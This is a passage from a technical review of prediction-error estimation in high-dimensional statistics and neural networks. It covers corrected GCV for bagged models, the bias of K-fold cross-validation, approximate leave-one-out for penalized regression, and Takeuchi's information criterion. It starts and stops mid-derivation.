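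For ridge regression, the paper drops the assumptions of a linear model and a normal distribution. It still requires the responses to have slightly more than four finite moments and the inputs to be linear mixtures of independent components. Under these conditions, the corrected criterion is consistent uniformly over all nonnegative penalties, unless p/k tends to one. This includes a penalty of zero, which gives averages of minimum-norm fits. The theory generally does not cover the lasso, because the error of a single lasso fit can be unbounded when the subsample is too small.

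The first set of simulations used 2,000 observations, 500 normally distributed inputs and 1,000 repetitions. GCV was clearly wrong for averages of ridge, lasso and elastic-net models, especially with few models or small subsamples, while the corrected version closely matched the true error. A second set used 6,000 observations, 1,200 inputs with heavier tails and a nonlinear true function. For averages of several ridge models, GCV failed most clearly when the subsamples were small or the penalty was close to zero. The corrected version remained accurate in those cases and for the lasso.

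The best penalty for a single model may not be best for an average of models, so the paper recommends using the same penalty for every model and choosing the value that minimizes corrected GCV for the whole ensemble. The number of models, M, is easier to choose because the expected error falls as M grows.

### Other losses and classifiers

*Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators* (Koriyama, Patil and colleagues, 2024) extends one of the pairwise error estimates to other smooth convex losses, including the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. The averaged models can have different losses, penalties and subsample sizes. The proof requires independent normal inputs and a linear model. The paper leaves open whether the estimate can also be written as a correction to GCV.

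They also find that when the penalty is close to zero and M is very large, the best subsample size tends to be no larger than p, even if the full data set has more observations than inputs. In one example, an average of lasso-type models that each interpolated their subsample predicted better than the best single lasso on all the data. Because models at or beyond the interpolation threshold can be useful in an average, the choice of error estimate matters more.

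In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Bootstrap Ensemble Classifiers*, Tiomoko, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2026) average linear classifiers that use a squared-error loss and a ridge penalty. They show that the average score of a new observation is approximately normal within each class. The mean and variance of this score give a formula for the misclassification rate, which an analyst can minimize over the penalty and the number of subsamples without cross-validation. Unlike corrected GCV, the formula depends on the mean and covariance of the inputs in each class, which are hard to estimate when p is comparable to n.

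## Cross-validation by folds and fast leave-one-out for penalized models

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) relies on a particular relation between training residuals and errors on new data, which early stopping and averaging can break. Measuring error on held-out observations does not require this relation, but the model is then fitted to fewer observations, which matters much more when p is comparable to n.

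### The bias of K-fold cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K equal parts, called folds. The analyst fits the model K times, omitting a different fold each time, and averages the errors on the omitted observations. Each fit uses n(K − 1)/K observations, so the number of parameters per observation rises from γ to γK/(K − 1). The average error is an unbiased estimate of the error at new inputs for a model trained on this smaller sample rather than all n observations.

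For least squares with a correct linear model and σ² = 1, the large-sample error at new inputs is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5. Five folds raise the ratio to 0.625 and give an estimate of 2.67. Ten folds raise it to 0.556 and give 2.25. With two folds, each fit has as many parameters as observations, which puts it on the interpolation threshold, where the expected error is infinite. As long as the fits stay below the threshold, the bias is

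σ²γ / [(1 − γ)(K(1 − γ) − 1)].

When γ is small, the bias is close to σ²γ/(K − 1), or σ²p/(n(K − 1)). This agrees with Burman's classical result for fixed p, which Burn (2025) quotes in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*. With 200 observations, five coefficients and five folds, the bias is only about 0.006, compared with an error of 1.03.

The table gives large-sample values for isotropic inputs and σ² = 1. Fits beyond the threshold use the minimum-norm solution, with a signal variance of 5.

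| γ | True error | Two folds | Five folds | Ten folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | infinite | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 9.56 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 11.45 | 4.56 | 5.03 | 6.41 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.57 |

At γ = 1.1, K-fold cross-validation greatly underestimates the true error, because removing observations moves the fit away from the peak. At γ = 0.9, five-fold cross-validation comes close to the true error only by coincidence, because the full fit lies just below the threshold and the five smaller fits lie just above it.

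A good penalty reduces the bias but does not remove it. With the best ridge penalty for each sample size, the true error at γ = 0.5 is 1.74 and the five-fold estimate is 2.00. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, found the same upward bias for the lasso. They simulated 500 datasets, each with 250 observations and 1,000 inputs, 50 of which affected the response. Cross-validation with three, five and ten folds overestimated the error, by less as the number of folds grew, and leave-one-out had the least bias.

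The bias can also change which model looks best. Suppose two nested models with 10 and 50 inputs have true errors of 4 and 3 when fitted to 100 observations. By the large-sample formula, five-fold cross-validation gives expected error estimates of 4.11 and 4.00, so sampling noise could easily reverse the order. Four folds give 4.15 and 4.50, which favours the wrong model even without noise.

### A single held-out set

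An analyst can instead set aside m observations once, fit the model to the rest and measure its error on the held-out set. With 1,000 observations, 500 inputs and m = 200, the least-squares model has an expected error of 2.67, the same as with five folds. The analyst can keep this model, which predicts worse than one fitted to all the data, or refit it to all 1,000 observations, in which case 2.67 overstates the final model's expected error.

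The estimate is also noisier than one from five folds, because it uses 200 errors instead of 1,000. For normal data its standard error is the model's error times √(2/m), or about 0.27 here. Holding out 50 observations reduces the expected error to 2.11 but raises the standard error to 0.42.

The held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the prediction error of the model fitted to the remaining data, whatever the fitting method and number of parameters. This requires only that the held-out observations be independent of the training data and come from the same distribution as future data.

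A large held-out set can also be used to compare many models. For misclassification rates, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded variables, implies that 10,000 held-out observations estimate one model's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points with probability at least 95 percent. For 1,000 models at once, the margin is 2.3 points. Neither figure depends on p, but both hold only if the analyst did not use the held-out data to fit the models. This is the simplest solution when data are plentiful, but the problem is harder when the analyst cannot spare the observations.

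### One Newton step for each omitted observation

Leave-one-out is K-fold cross-validation with K = n. For least squares with 100 observations and 50 inputs, its bias is only about 0.02, but in general it requires n fits. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020) show in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error* that leave-one-out estimates generally behave well when p is comparable to n. A fast approximation therefore only has to come close to the exact leave-one-out value.

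Suppose β̂ minimizes the sum of the losses ℓ(yᵢ; xᵢᵀβ) plus a penalty λ Σ r(βⱼ). Let ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss on observation i with respect to its prediction, evaluated at β̂. The gradient of the full objective is zero at β̂, so removing observation i leaves a gradient of −ℓ′ᵢxᵢ. One step of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, then approximates the minimizer without observation i.

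The curvature matrix is different for each omitted observation, but a standard matrix identity expresses all n inverses in terms of a single one,

A = (Σ ℓ″ₖxₖxₖᵀ + λD)⁻¹,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives r″(β̂ⱼ). The approximate leave-one-out prediction is

xᵢᵀβ̂ + wᵢℓ′ᵢ, with wᵢ = aᵢ/(1 − ℓ″ᵢaᵢ) and aᵢ = xᵢᵀAxᵢ.

If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ″ᵢ is 1, aᵢ is the leverage hᵢᵢ, and the formula reduces to dividing the residual by 1 − hᵢᵢ. The formula is exact for ridge regression because the objective is quadratic, so one Newton step reaches its minimum.

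For example, in logistic regression, a "yes" observation with fitted log-odds of 2 has a fitted probability of 0.88, so ℓ′ᵢ = −0.119 and ℓ″ᵢ = 0.105. If aᵢ = 4, the weight wᵢ is 6.9, and leaving out the observation lowers its predicted log-odds to about 1.18, a probability of 0.76, and raises its deviance from 0.25 to 0.54. Averaging these leave-one-out deviances over all observations estimates the deviance on new data, which AIC underestimates badly when p/n is 0.3.

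### Penalties with corners

The lasso penalty |βⱼ| has a corner at zero, where its second derivative does not exist. Rahnama Rad and Maleki replace it with a smooth function that approaches |βⱼ| as a parameter α grows. The curvature of this function at zero is α/2, which grows without limit, so the Newton step leaves zero coefficients at zero. At any other value the curvature vanishes. In the limit, the formula therefore uses only the inputs that the lasso has kept. For squared error it becomes

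(1/n) Σ [(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)]², where H = X_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_Sᵀ

and X_S contains the columns of the inputs with nonzero coefficients. The residuals come from the lasso, but the leverages are those of ordinary least squares on the selected inputs. The leverages add up to the number of selected inputs, whose expected value is the lasso's degrees of freedom.

This formula assumes that omitting an observation does not change which inputs the lasso selects. In practice the selection often changes, so the formula's accuracy needs a separate explanation.

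### The original experiments and bound

Rahnama Rad and Maleki compared approximate with exact leave-one-out for linear, logistic and Poisson regression with correlated inputs. They tested five observations per input, one observation per input, and ten inputs per observation. The two estimates were close over a wide range of penalties, but the approximation was less accurate at extremely small penalties, particularly when p exceeded n. They consider this a minor problem because the best penalties tended to be much larger, but it matters to an analyst studying nearly interpolating models.

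Their largest example used recordings of nerve cells in a rat's brain, with 3,133 observations and 10,000 inputs. Approximate leave-one-out took 7 seconds, and exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds (almost 17 hours). The two agreed closely, even though most entries of the input matrix were zero, which violates the theory's assumptions.

When p and n grow in proportion, the theory bounds the difference between the two estimates by a power of log n divided by √n. It requires normal inputs, a smooth loss and penalty, and an objective whose curvature stays above a positive constant, but it does not require most coefficients to be zero. The bound grows without limit as the smooth penalty approaches the lasso penalty, so it does not cover the lasso formula.

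### Error bounds for nonsmooth penalties

*Approximate Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Regression with ℓ₁ Regularizers* (Auddy, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to the elastic net by bounding how many inputs enter or leave the model when an observation is omitted. Its explicit results imply a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/24), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving that bound takes about 17 million times as many observations, compared with four times as many at a rate of 1/√n.

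Three later analyses reach or nearly reach 1/√n. Bellec (2025), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I*, does so without tracking the selected inputs. For normal inputs with covariance Σ, the exact leave-one-out prediction is close to xᵢᵀβ̂ + tr(ΣA)ℓ′ᵢ, where the weight tr(ΣA) is the same for every observation. Bellec proves that the individual weights wᵢ are close to this common weight, so the approximate and exact predictions are also close to each other. The common weight plays the same role as b in the equations for unpenalized logistic regression.

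For squared error with normal inputs and noise and any convex penalty, Bellec also shows that all leverages Hᵢᵢ lie within order √(log n/n) of their average. Approximate leave-one-out and GCV should therefore nearly agree in this setting, provided the average leverage stays away from 1.

*On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) explains why a wrong assumption about the selected inputs does so little harm. It covers penalties that keep or drop inputs in blocks of bounded size, including the group lasso, combined with a ridge penalty. Up to logarithmic factors, leaving out one observation causes only about √n blocks to switch between being kept and dropped. These blocks are close to the boundary between the two, and each moves by about 1/√n, so the sum of their squared movements is of order √n · (1/n) = 1/√n.

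An automated research system built on Google's Gemini 4 model found the proof. The program Lean checked the main theorem, and the human authors verified and edited the argument. The theorem covers a refit restricted to the selected blocks, but analysts would use a single Newton step instead. A complete guarantee for the fast formula would also have to include the error of that step.

*Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (Bellec, 2026) removes most restrictions on the form of the penalty. Previously, there was no explicit formula for A for a general convex penalty R. This November sequel constructs A from the derivatives of the function that maps a vector v to the coefficients β minimizing R(β) − vᵀβ. The construction uses only the observed data, the loss and the penalty, and it reproduces the known formulas for smooth penalties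 and the group lasso. The construction and the statistical guarantees have been checked in Lean.

The table compares the assumptions. A penalty is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Adding a ridge penalty ensures this. All the results assume normal inputs and a bounded p/n.

| Analysis | Penalty | Loss | Difference from exact leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
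| Rahnama Rad and Maleki | Smooth | Smooth, including logistic and Poisson | Power of log n, divided by √n |
| Auddy and colleagues | Elastic net | Squared error with normal noise and isotropic inputs | n^(−1/24), apart from logarithms |
| Bellec, part I | Smooth, elastic net or group lasso, strongly convex | Smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives | 1/√n |
| Lin and colleagues | Blockwise, plus ridge | Smooth; allows squared error with heavy-tailed noise | (log n)^(3/2)/√n, for the restricted refit |
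| Bellec, part II | Any finite, strongly convex penalty | Bounded derivative that changes at a limited rate | 1/√n |

These rates are fast enough in practice. Lin and colleagues note that exact leave-one-out generally estimates the true error to within order 1/√n, so the approximation adds little further error.

The assumptions do not cover some common uses. The plain lasso is not strongly convex, although Bellec's first paper shows that approximate leave-one-out consistently estimates its absolute prediction error if few enough true coefficients are nonzero. The theorems also treat the penalty as fixed in advance, while analysts usually choose it by minimizing the estimated error. Lin and colleagues state that choosing the penalty this way needs a separate analysis.

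### Exact leave-one-out for the lasso

Burn's algorithm computes the exact leave-one-out error for the lasso at every penalty, without assuming that the selected inputs stay the same. As the penalty changes, the lasso coefficients change linearly until an input enters or leaves the model. Each leave-one-out error is therefore piecewise linear, and the average squared error is piecewise quadratic. The algorithm tracks the coefficients for all n reduced data sets and saves time by sharing matrix calculations between them.

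On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs, the algorithm took 0.004 seconds and found seven local minima. The two lowest values differed by about 0.01 percent, although they belonged to models with seven and eight inputs. For 71 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes, it took 3.4 seconds. The slowest example, with 44,484 observations and 252 inputs, took almost six minutes.

Burn also compared the exact and approximate versions in eight simulated settings with 800 or 1,600 observations, where the number of inputs was half, equal to or twice the number of observations. In the largest setting, the exact version took 236 seconds and the approximate version 0.16 seconds. The prediction errors of the chosen models, relative to the signal variance, never differed by more than 0.002. The two versions sometimes selected considerably different numbers of inputs, for example 59 with the exact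 version and 33 with the approximate one. The approximation was good enough for prediction, but an analyst who wants to interpret the selected inputs has more reason to use the exact version.

### The distributional-bias objection

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, object that leave-one-out makes the training data depend on the omitted response. Removing a high response lowers the average of the rest, and removing a low one raises it. With 50 "yes" and 50 "no" responses, a model that always predicts the share of "yes" responses in its training data predicts a "yes" probability of 49/99 for each omitted "yes" and 50/99 for each omitted "no", so every "no" ranks above every "yes".

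This ordering gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0, although guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a random "yes" receives a higher score than a random "no". Austin and colleagues found the same effect in penalized logistic regression on pure noise, where the average AUC was 0.23. Random forests were much less affected, with an average of 0.48. The effect is strongest under heavy penalties, which pull predictions towards the training average, so choosing a penalty by AUC favours penalties that are too weak.

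They correct this by removing one more training observation each time, chosen at random from the class opposite to the omitted one, so that every training set has the same share of "yes" responses. This brought the AUC on pure noise back to about 0.5. On 49 real data sets, each cut down to 50 observations, it raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. In four analyses based on published biomedical studies, the gains were smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021.

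The objection does not apply to the average squared error. If a model predicts the mean of its training responses, its leave-one-out error on observation i is (yᵢ − ȳ)n/(n − 1), where ȳ is the mean of all n responses. The average of the squared errors has expectation σ²n/(n − 1), which is the expected squared error when a mean estimated from n − 1 observations predicts a new one. The dependence between the omitted response and the training mean therefore causes no bias. More generally, when the data are independent draws, each omitted observation is independent of the others, so any loss computed separately for each observation has the correct expectation for a sample of n − 1.

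The problem arises when an analyst pools predictions from different fits and compares them with each other, as when computing an AUC. In regression, Austin and colleagues measured performance by R², the share of variance explained, and found only a small effect. On pure noise, the median R² was −0.016 with ordinary leave-one-out and −0.009 with rebalancing. The objection matters for ranking classifiers by AUC, but can be disregarded when using exact or approximate leave-one-out to estimate squared error or deviance.

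### Non-convex models

The bounds for approximate leave-one-out all assume a convex loss and a convex penalty. Those for nonsmooth problems also rely on strong convexity, which ensures a single minimum that moves only slightly when one observation is left out. A neural network's objective can have several minima of almost equal height. Omitting an observation may then change which one training reaches, and a Newton step from the old minimum cannot predict that change. The curvature matrix may also have zero or negative eigenvalues, so that A does not exist or the step leads away from a minimum. Auddy and colleagues cite a method for speeding up cross-validation in sparse linear regression with certain non-convex penalties, but their own theorem does not cover such penalties.

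Interpolation adds another difficulty. If a network fits every response exactly under squared error, every ℓ′ᵢ is zero, so with any finite weight the formula returns the training response. Ridge regression has a usable limit at zero penalty, but none of these theorems establishes a similar limit for trained networks.

Held-out sets and K-fold cross-validation do not depend on convexity, so they remain valid for neural networks, but K-fold estimates the error of a model trained on a smaller sample. In Belkin and colleagues' network experiment with 4,000 digits, the threshold was near 40,000 parameters. Five-fold cross-validation would train on 3,200 images at a time, so if the threshold stays at ten parameters per training image, it would fall to about 32,000. A network with 32,000 parameters would then be below the threshold when trained on all the data but close to it in every fold, and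 cross-validation could make it look much worse than it is.

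## Takeuchi's criterion in neural networks

Cross-validation requires training a neural network several times, whereas Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) needs only one trained network and two matrices of derivatives. If the derivatives come from the training data, TIC's correction disappears when the network interpolates. In the experiments that support TIC, the derivatives came from held-out data, which already contain information about the gap.

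### The criterion and its link to AIC

Let H be the average curvature of the loss, the p × p matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Let C be the covariance of the per-example gradients, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on one example. On the scale of average loss,

TIC = training loss + tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, multiplying by 2n gives the usual formula on the deviance scale.

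The derivation follows the one for AIC. Each half of the gap is approximately ½(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀), where θ̂ is the fitted parameter vector and θ₀ the best one. The expected gradient is zero at θ₀, but the average gradient over n training examples is random, with covariance C/n. This moves the minimum by H⁻¹ times the average gradient, so θ̂ − θ₀ has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n. Each half then averages ½ tr(H⁻¹C)/n, and the two sum to TIC's correction, tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

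If the model is correct, H and C both equal the Fisher information matrix F, the average of ggᵀ over responses drawn from the model. The trace is then p, and TIC reduces to AIC.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference by estimating a mean under the loss ½‖x − θ‖². H is the identity matrix and C is the covariance matrix of the data. For 100 observations of ten variables, each with variance 4, TIC's correction is 40/100 = 0.4. AIC's is 10/100 = 0.1, because it assumes the variance of 1 implied by this loss. The expected training loss is 19.8 and the expected loss on new data is 20.2, a gap of 0.4, which TIC's correction matches exactly.

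### What fails in a large network

TIC needs the inverse of H, which may not exist. When a network with one output fits n responses exactly under squared error, H computed on the training data is an average of n matrices of rank one. Its rank is therefore at most n, so it has no inverse if p exceeds n.

More data may not remove the flat directions in a network's loss. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so the loss is flat in one direction for each unit at any sample size.

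The minimizer is not unique either. Swapping two hidden units gives a different parameter vector with the same predictions, and a network with p > n usually has a continuous set of exact fits. TIC's derivation requires a single θ₀ and a θ̂ that is approximately normal around it. Statisticians call models that violate these conditions singular, and the Bayesian criterion WAIC is designed to cover them.

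Interpolation causes a more basic problem, which no substitute for the inverse can fix. Under the loss ½(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))², an exact fit gives

∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = −(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ̂)) ∇f(xᵢ; θ̂) = 0 for every training example i,

C = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)ᵀ = 0, so tr(H⁻¹C)/n = 0 with any finite matrix in place of H⁻¹.

The gap, meanwhile, equals the entire error on new data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) notes the same imbalance near a minimum that fits the training data almost perfectly, where the individual gradients are close to zero but H generally is not. GCV has a usable limit because its numerator and denominator vanish together, whereas in TIC only C vanishes.

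Classification leads to a similar result, although the loss never reaches zero. Suppose a two-class logistic regression gives the wrong label probability ε on every training example. Then C is proportional to ε² and H to ε(1 − ε), so their ratio is ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.01, each direction adds only about 0.01 to the trace.

### Training data or new data

Least squares shows how much the choice of data matters. C is the average of eᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the residual, so it contains the squared errors on whichever data the analyst uses. The table gives large-sample values, on the scale of squared error, for isotropic normal inputs with a noise variance of 1 and a signal variance of 5.

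| γ = p/n | Actual gap | TIC's correction, true H and C at θ₀ | From training data | From new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.90 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 5.61 | 20.0 | 0 | 112 |

With the true matrices, the correction is 2γ, the same as Cp's. When the matrices are estimated from the training data, the correction is 2γ(1 − γ) up to the threshold, so it shrinks as the gap becomes very large.

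With new data, the correction is 2γ times the error at new inputs. For an interpolating model, that error is the gap. Among interpolating models with the same γ, TIC would therefore correlate perfectly with the gap but be 2γ times as large. This correlation would not help the analyst, who could use the same labelled data to measure the gap directly.

### The first tests on small networks

Murata and colleagues rediscovered TIC in 1994 in work on neural networks. Thomas and colleagues tested it on deep networks and knew of no earlier experiment that had done so. They shrank images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the full matrices.

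Their first experiment used networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,000 photographs of house numbers. The networks had 8 to 100 hidden units, or about 500 to 6,000 parameters, and those with more than 20 hidden units could fit the training images completely. In a second series, they kept 70 hidden units and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. TIC followed the gap more closely than either AIC or sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input.

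A broader comparison covered five architectures, three image datasets and training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 images, with several learning rates and batch sizes. TIC was again closely related to the gap. The trace of H alone was much less closely related to it, which supports the argument that an estimate of the gap must account for gradient noise as well as curvature.

Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test images because their definition of TIC requires matrices for the true data distribution. Their results therefore show that TIC is informative when an analyst has labelled test data, but they do not show that it can replace such data.

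The results also depend on how they handled the singular H. They discarded every direction whose curvature was below a thousandth of the largest. A lower cut-off sometimes made TIC very noisy, and a higher one made it far too small.

They also tested two versions that take less computation. The first, which replaces H with F, gave almost the same results. The second, the ratio tr(C)/tr(F), requires no matrix inverse. It worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones. In the trained networks, C and F were nearly proportional. If C = αF and k directions remain after the cut-off, the trace is kα and the ratio is α. The ratio can then rank networks with similar k, but it gives the size of the gap only if k is known.

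### More than 5,000 networks

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extended the test to networks of practical size. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), TinyMNIST (a version of MNIST with smaller images), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs). The largest network, VGG-16, has about 134 million parameters, or 3,358 per training image.

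Within each of 15 combinations of architecture and data, Naganuma and colleagues varied the learning rate, momentum and other training settings. They then correlated TIC's correction with the absolute difference between training and test loss. They estimated H and C on validation images and, as in the earlier study, did not use the training data for this.

Unlike the standard form given above, their printed formula for TIC has a minus sign before the loss and does not divide the trace by n. Because n is constant within a single combination, the missing factor does not affect the correlation between the correction and the gap. It would matter when adding the correction to the loss.

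The full H would take about 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a much smaller image network than VGG-16. Naganuma and colleagues therefore used several approximations:

- They replaced H with F and estimated F by drawing one label per image from the network's own predictions.
- They ignored interactions between layers, or kept only the diagonals of both matrices.
- For the cheapest version, they used tr(C)/tr(F), which is a lower bound on the diagonal version.

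On VGG-16, the diagonal version took about 13 seconds and the ratio about 11.

The paper justifies the first step by stating that H and F are equal for networks with ReLU units and the usual classification loss. This is true within each layer but not in general between layers, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. The diagonals and traces are still equal, which is enough for the approximations for large networks.

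The lower bound can be extremely loose. In the least-squares example, H and C are both proportional to the identity, so the trace is p times the ratio. For a network with 134 million parameters, the ratio may still rank models well, but it cannot be used as TIC's correction without separate calibration.

### The correlations

Naganuma and colleagues expected TIC to work in the neural tangent kernel regime. A network is in this regime if it is so wide that its gradients hardly change during training. Its output is then almost linear in the parameters:

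f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_start) + ∇f(x; θ_start)ᵀ(θ − θ_start).

Training such a network amounts to regression on gradients, the case in which GCV was accurate. Naganuma and colleagues used the ratio p/n as a practical indicator of the regime.

The next table shows results for the ratio tr(C)/tr(F). Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the networks, while Pearson's linear correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. A linear network has no activation functions, and skip connections carry values past one or more layers.

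| Network and data | p/n | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| 3 layers, linear, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 3 layers, linear, skip connections, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 2 layers, TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| 6 layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 6 layers, linear, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
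| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The rank correlation was at least 0.59 in every combination with p/n of 2.5 or more. The traces of H, F and C did not predict the gap on their own.

Two further experiments changed p/n more directly. When the three-layer linear network was trained on only 5 percent of the TinyMNIST images, p/n rose from 0.02 to 0.36 and the rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.81. Making a nonlinear network with skip connections much wider raised p/n from 0.02 to 13.9 and the rank correlation from −0.19 to 0.83.

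The approximation sometimes changed the result. For the two-layer network, the rank correlation was 0.53 with the full matrices, −0.31 with their diagonals and −0.46 with the ratio. For the three-layer nonlinear network without skip connections, it was negative even with the full matrices. TIC's failure here is odd because these networks have far fewer parameters than observations, which is the case Takeuchi's derivation covers.

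### Does the kernel regime explain the results?

Naganuma and colleagues offer a proof that TIC equals the expected gap in the kernel regime. The proof assumes that the training loss has a unique minimizer and that the fitted parameters are asymptotically normal. They argue that the kernel regime guarantees both, but this does not follow when p exceeds n.

The minimizer is still not unique, because gradient descent only selects one of the many exact fits. The paper also infers that F is invertible because it shares its eigenvalues with the kernel matrix, but the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. For a network with one output, the kernel matrix is n × n and the F computed from the same data is p × p, so F has at least p − n zero eigenvalues.

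They base asymptotic normality on a theorem about wide networks with random starting weights. That theorem describes how predictions vary with the starting weights, whereas TIC depends on how the fitted parameters vary with the training sample. In the simplest example of the kernel regime, least squares with more inputs than observations, none of the three versions of TIC gives the right gap in general.

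The experiments don't establish that the networks were in the kernel regime either. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that a high p/n is not enough, because the learning rate, starting weights and architecture also matter. They left out batch normalization and data augmentation to stay closer to the regime, but did not measure how much the kernel changed during training. The correlation also depends on more than p/n. In three-layer linear networks with a p/n of 0.02, it was 0.28 without skip connections and 0.93 with them.

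The use of validation data suggests a simpler explanation. Under squared error with one output, the ratio is

tr(C)/tr(F) = E[e²‖∇f‖²] / E[‖∇f‖²],

where e is the prediction error. This is a weighted average of squared errors on the data used for the calculation. With validation data, it is a weighted validation error, and for networks with almost no training error, the gap is close to the error on new data.

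For classification, the ratio compares the actual squared gradients with those expected if the network's probabilities were correct. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, that example adds 0.98 times the squared gradient of the output to the numerator and 0.01 times the same quantity to the denominator. The ratio is therefore large when a network is confidently wrong on validation images. Used separately, tr(C) and tr(F) fail, perhaps because each depends on the size of the output's gradients, which partly cancels in the ratio.

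Naganuma and colleagues compare the ratio as a predictor of the gap only with each trace separately. An obvious further test would be to compare it with the ordinary validation loss.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, a benchmark that Naganuma co-wrote, gives a much less favourable result. It calculates the diagonal version of TIC's correction without using test images. Across three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correction's average Kendall rank correlation with the ordinary train–test gap was 0.08, compared with 0.77 for ResNet-8 in the larger study. The correlation was 0.32 when only the learning rate varied, but −0.23 when only weight decay varied, meaning that TIC tended to rank those networks in the wrong order.

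The benchmark also differs in its architectures, training settings and approximation, so the data source may not be the only reason the results differ. But its result is more relevant to an analyst who wants to estimate the gap without test data.

The treatment of nearly flat directions also adds uncertainty. A direction with curvature h and gradient variance c contributes c/h to the trace. Damping adds a constant λ to every curvature before inverting, which changes the contribution to c/(h + λ), or about c/λ when h is much smaller than λ. A cut-off like the one in the earlier study sets the contribution to zero when h falls below a threshold. Takeuchi's derivation doesn't specify λ or the threshold, and in a network with millions of nearly flat directions, the choice could determine most of the result.

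### Stopping unpromising training runs

Naganuma and colleagues also used TIC to search for good training settings with successive halving, which trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst and continues training the rest. This method usually ranks candidates by validation loss, which can fluctuate a good deal early in training. In a trial with ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, ranking by TIC kept the candidate that would have finished first, while ranking by validation loss kept the one that would have finished third.

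The trial covers only one combination of network and data, so the difference could be due to chance. It also doesn't show that TIC reduces the need for held-out data, since TIC used validation images too. Naganuma and colleagues support the method with Stone's result that such criteria are asymptotically equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation. That result assumes a fixed number of parameters, so it doesn't cover a network with 123 parameters per image.

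### TIC as a large-sample limit

Takahashi (2025), in *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models*, recovers TIC in a different way, using the replica method from statistical physics. This approach also gives predictions for smaller samples. The replica method calculates averages over random data sets by analysing r copies of a model and extrapolating the result to r = 0, a step that generally lacks a rigorous proof. Takahashi approximates the joint distribution of the copies by a normal distribution, without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

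In the resulting description, the fitted parameters before the inclusion of an observation z are a random vector θ. Including z moves them to the vector θ* that minimizes

(n/2)(θ* − θ)ᵀ χ⁻¹ (θ* − θ) + ℓ(θ*; z),

where χ⁻¹ is a matrix that plays the role of H. The expected gap is the average of ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ*; z), the amount by which including an observation lowers its own loss.

When n is large, adding an observation z to the training set moves the parameters only slightly, by about −χg/n, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. The loss on z falls by about gᵀχg/n. In this limit χ is approximately H⁻¹, so the average fall is about tr(H⁻¹C)/n, which is TIC's correction. This step requires an invertible H and a large sample for a given model, so it does not justify TIC for networks with p > n. One of Takahashi's equations defines χ⁻¹ in this limit by the covariance of the gradients, which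 would turn TIC into AIC, but the paper's text correctly describes χ⁻¹ as the curvature.

For linear regression with squared error, the calculation does not need the large-sample limit. Including an observation divides its error by 1 + χ(x), where χ(x) measures how strongly the prediction at x responds to that observation. The expected gap is therefore

E[(1 − 1/(1 + χ(x))²) e²],

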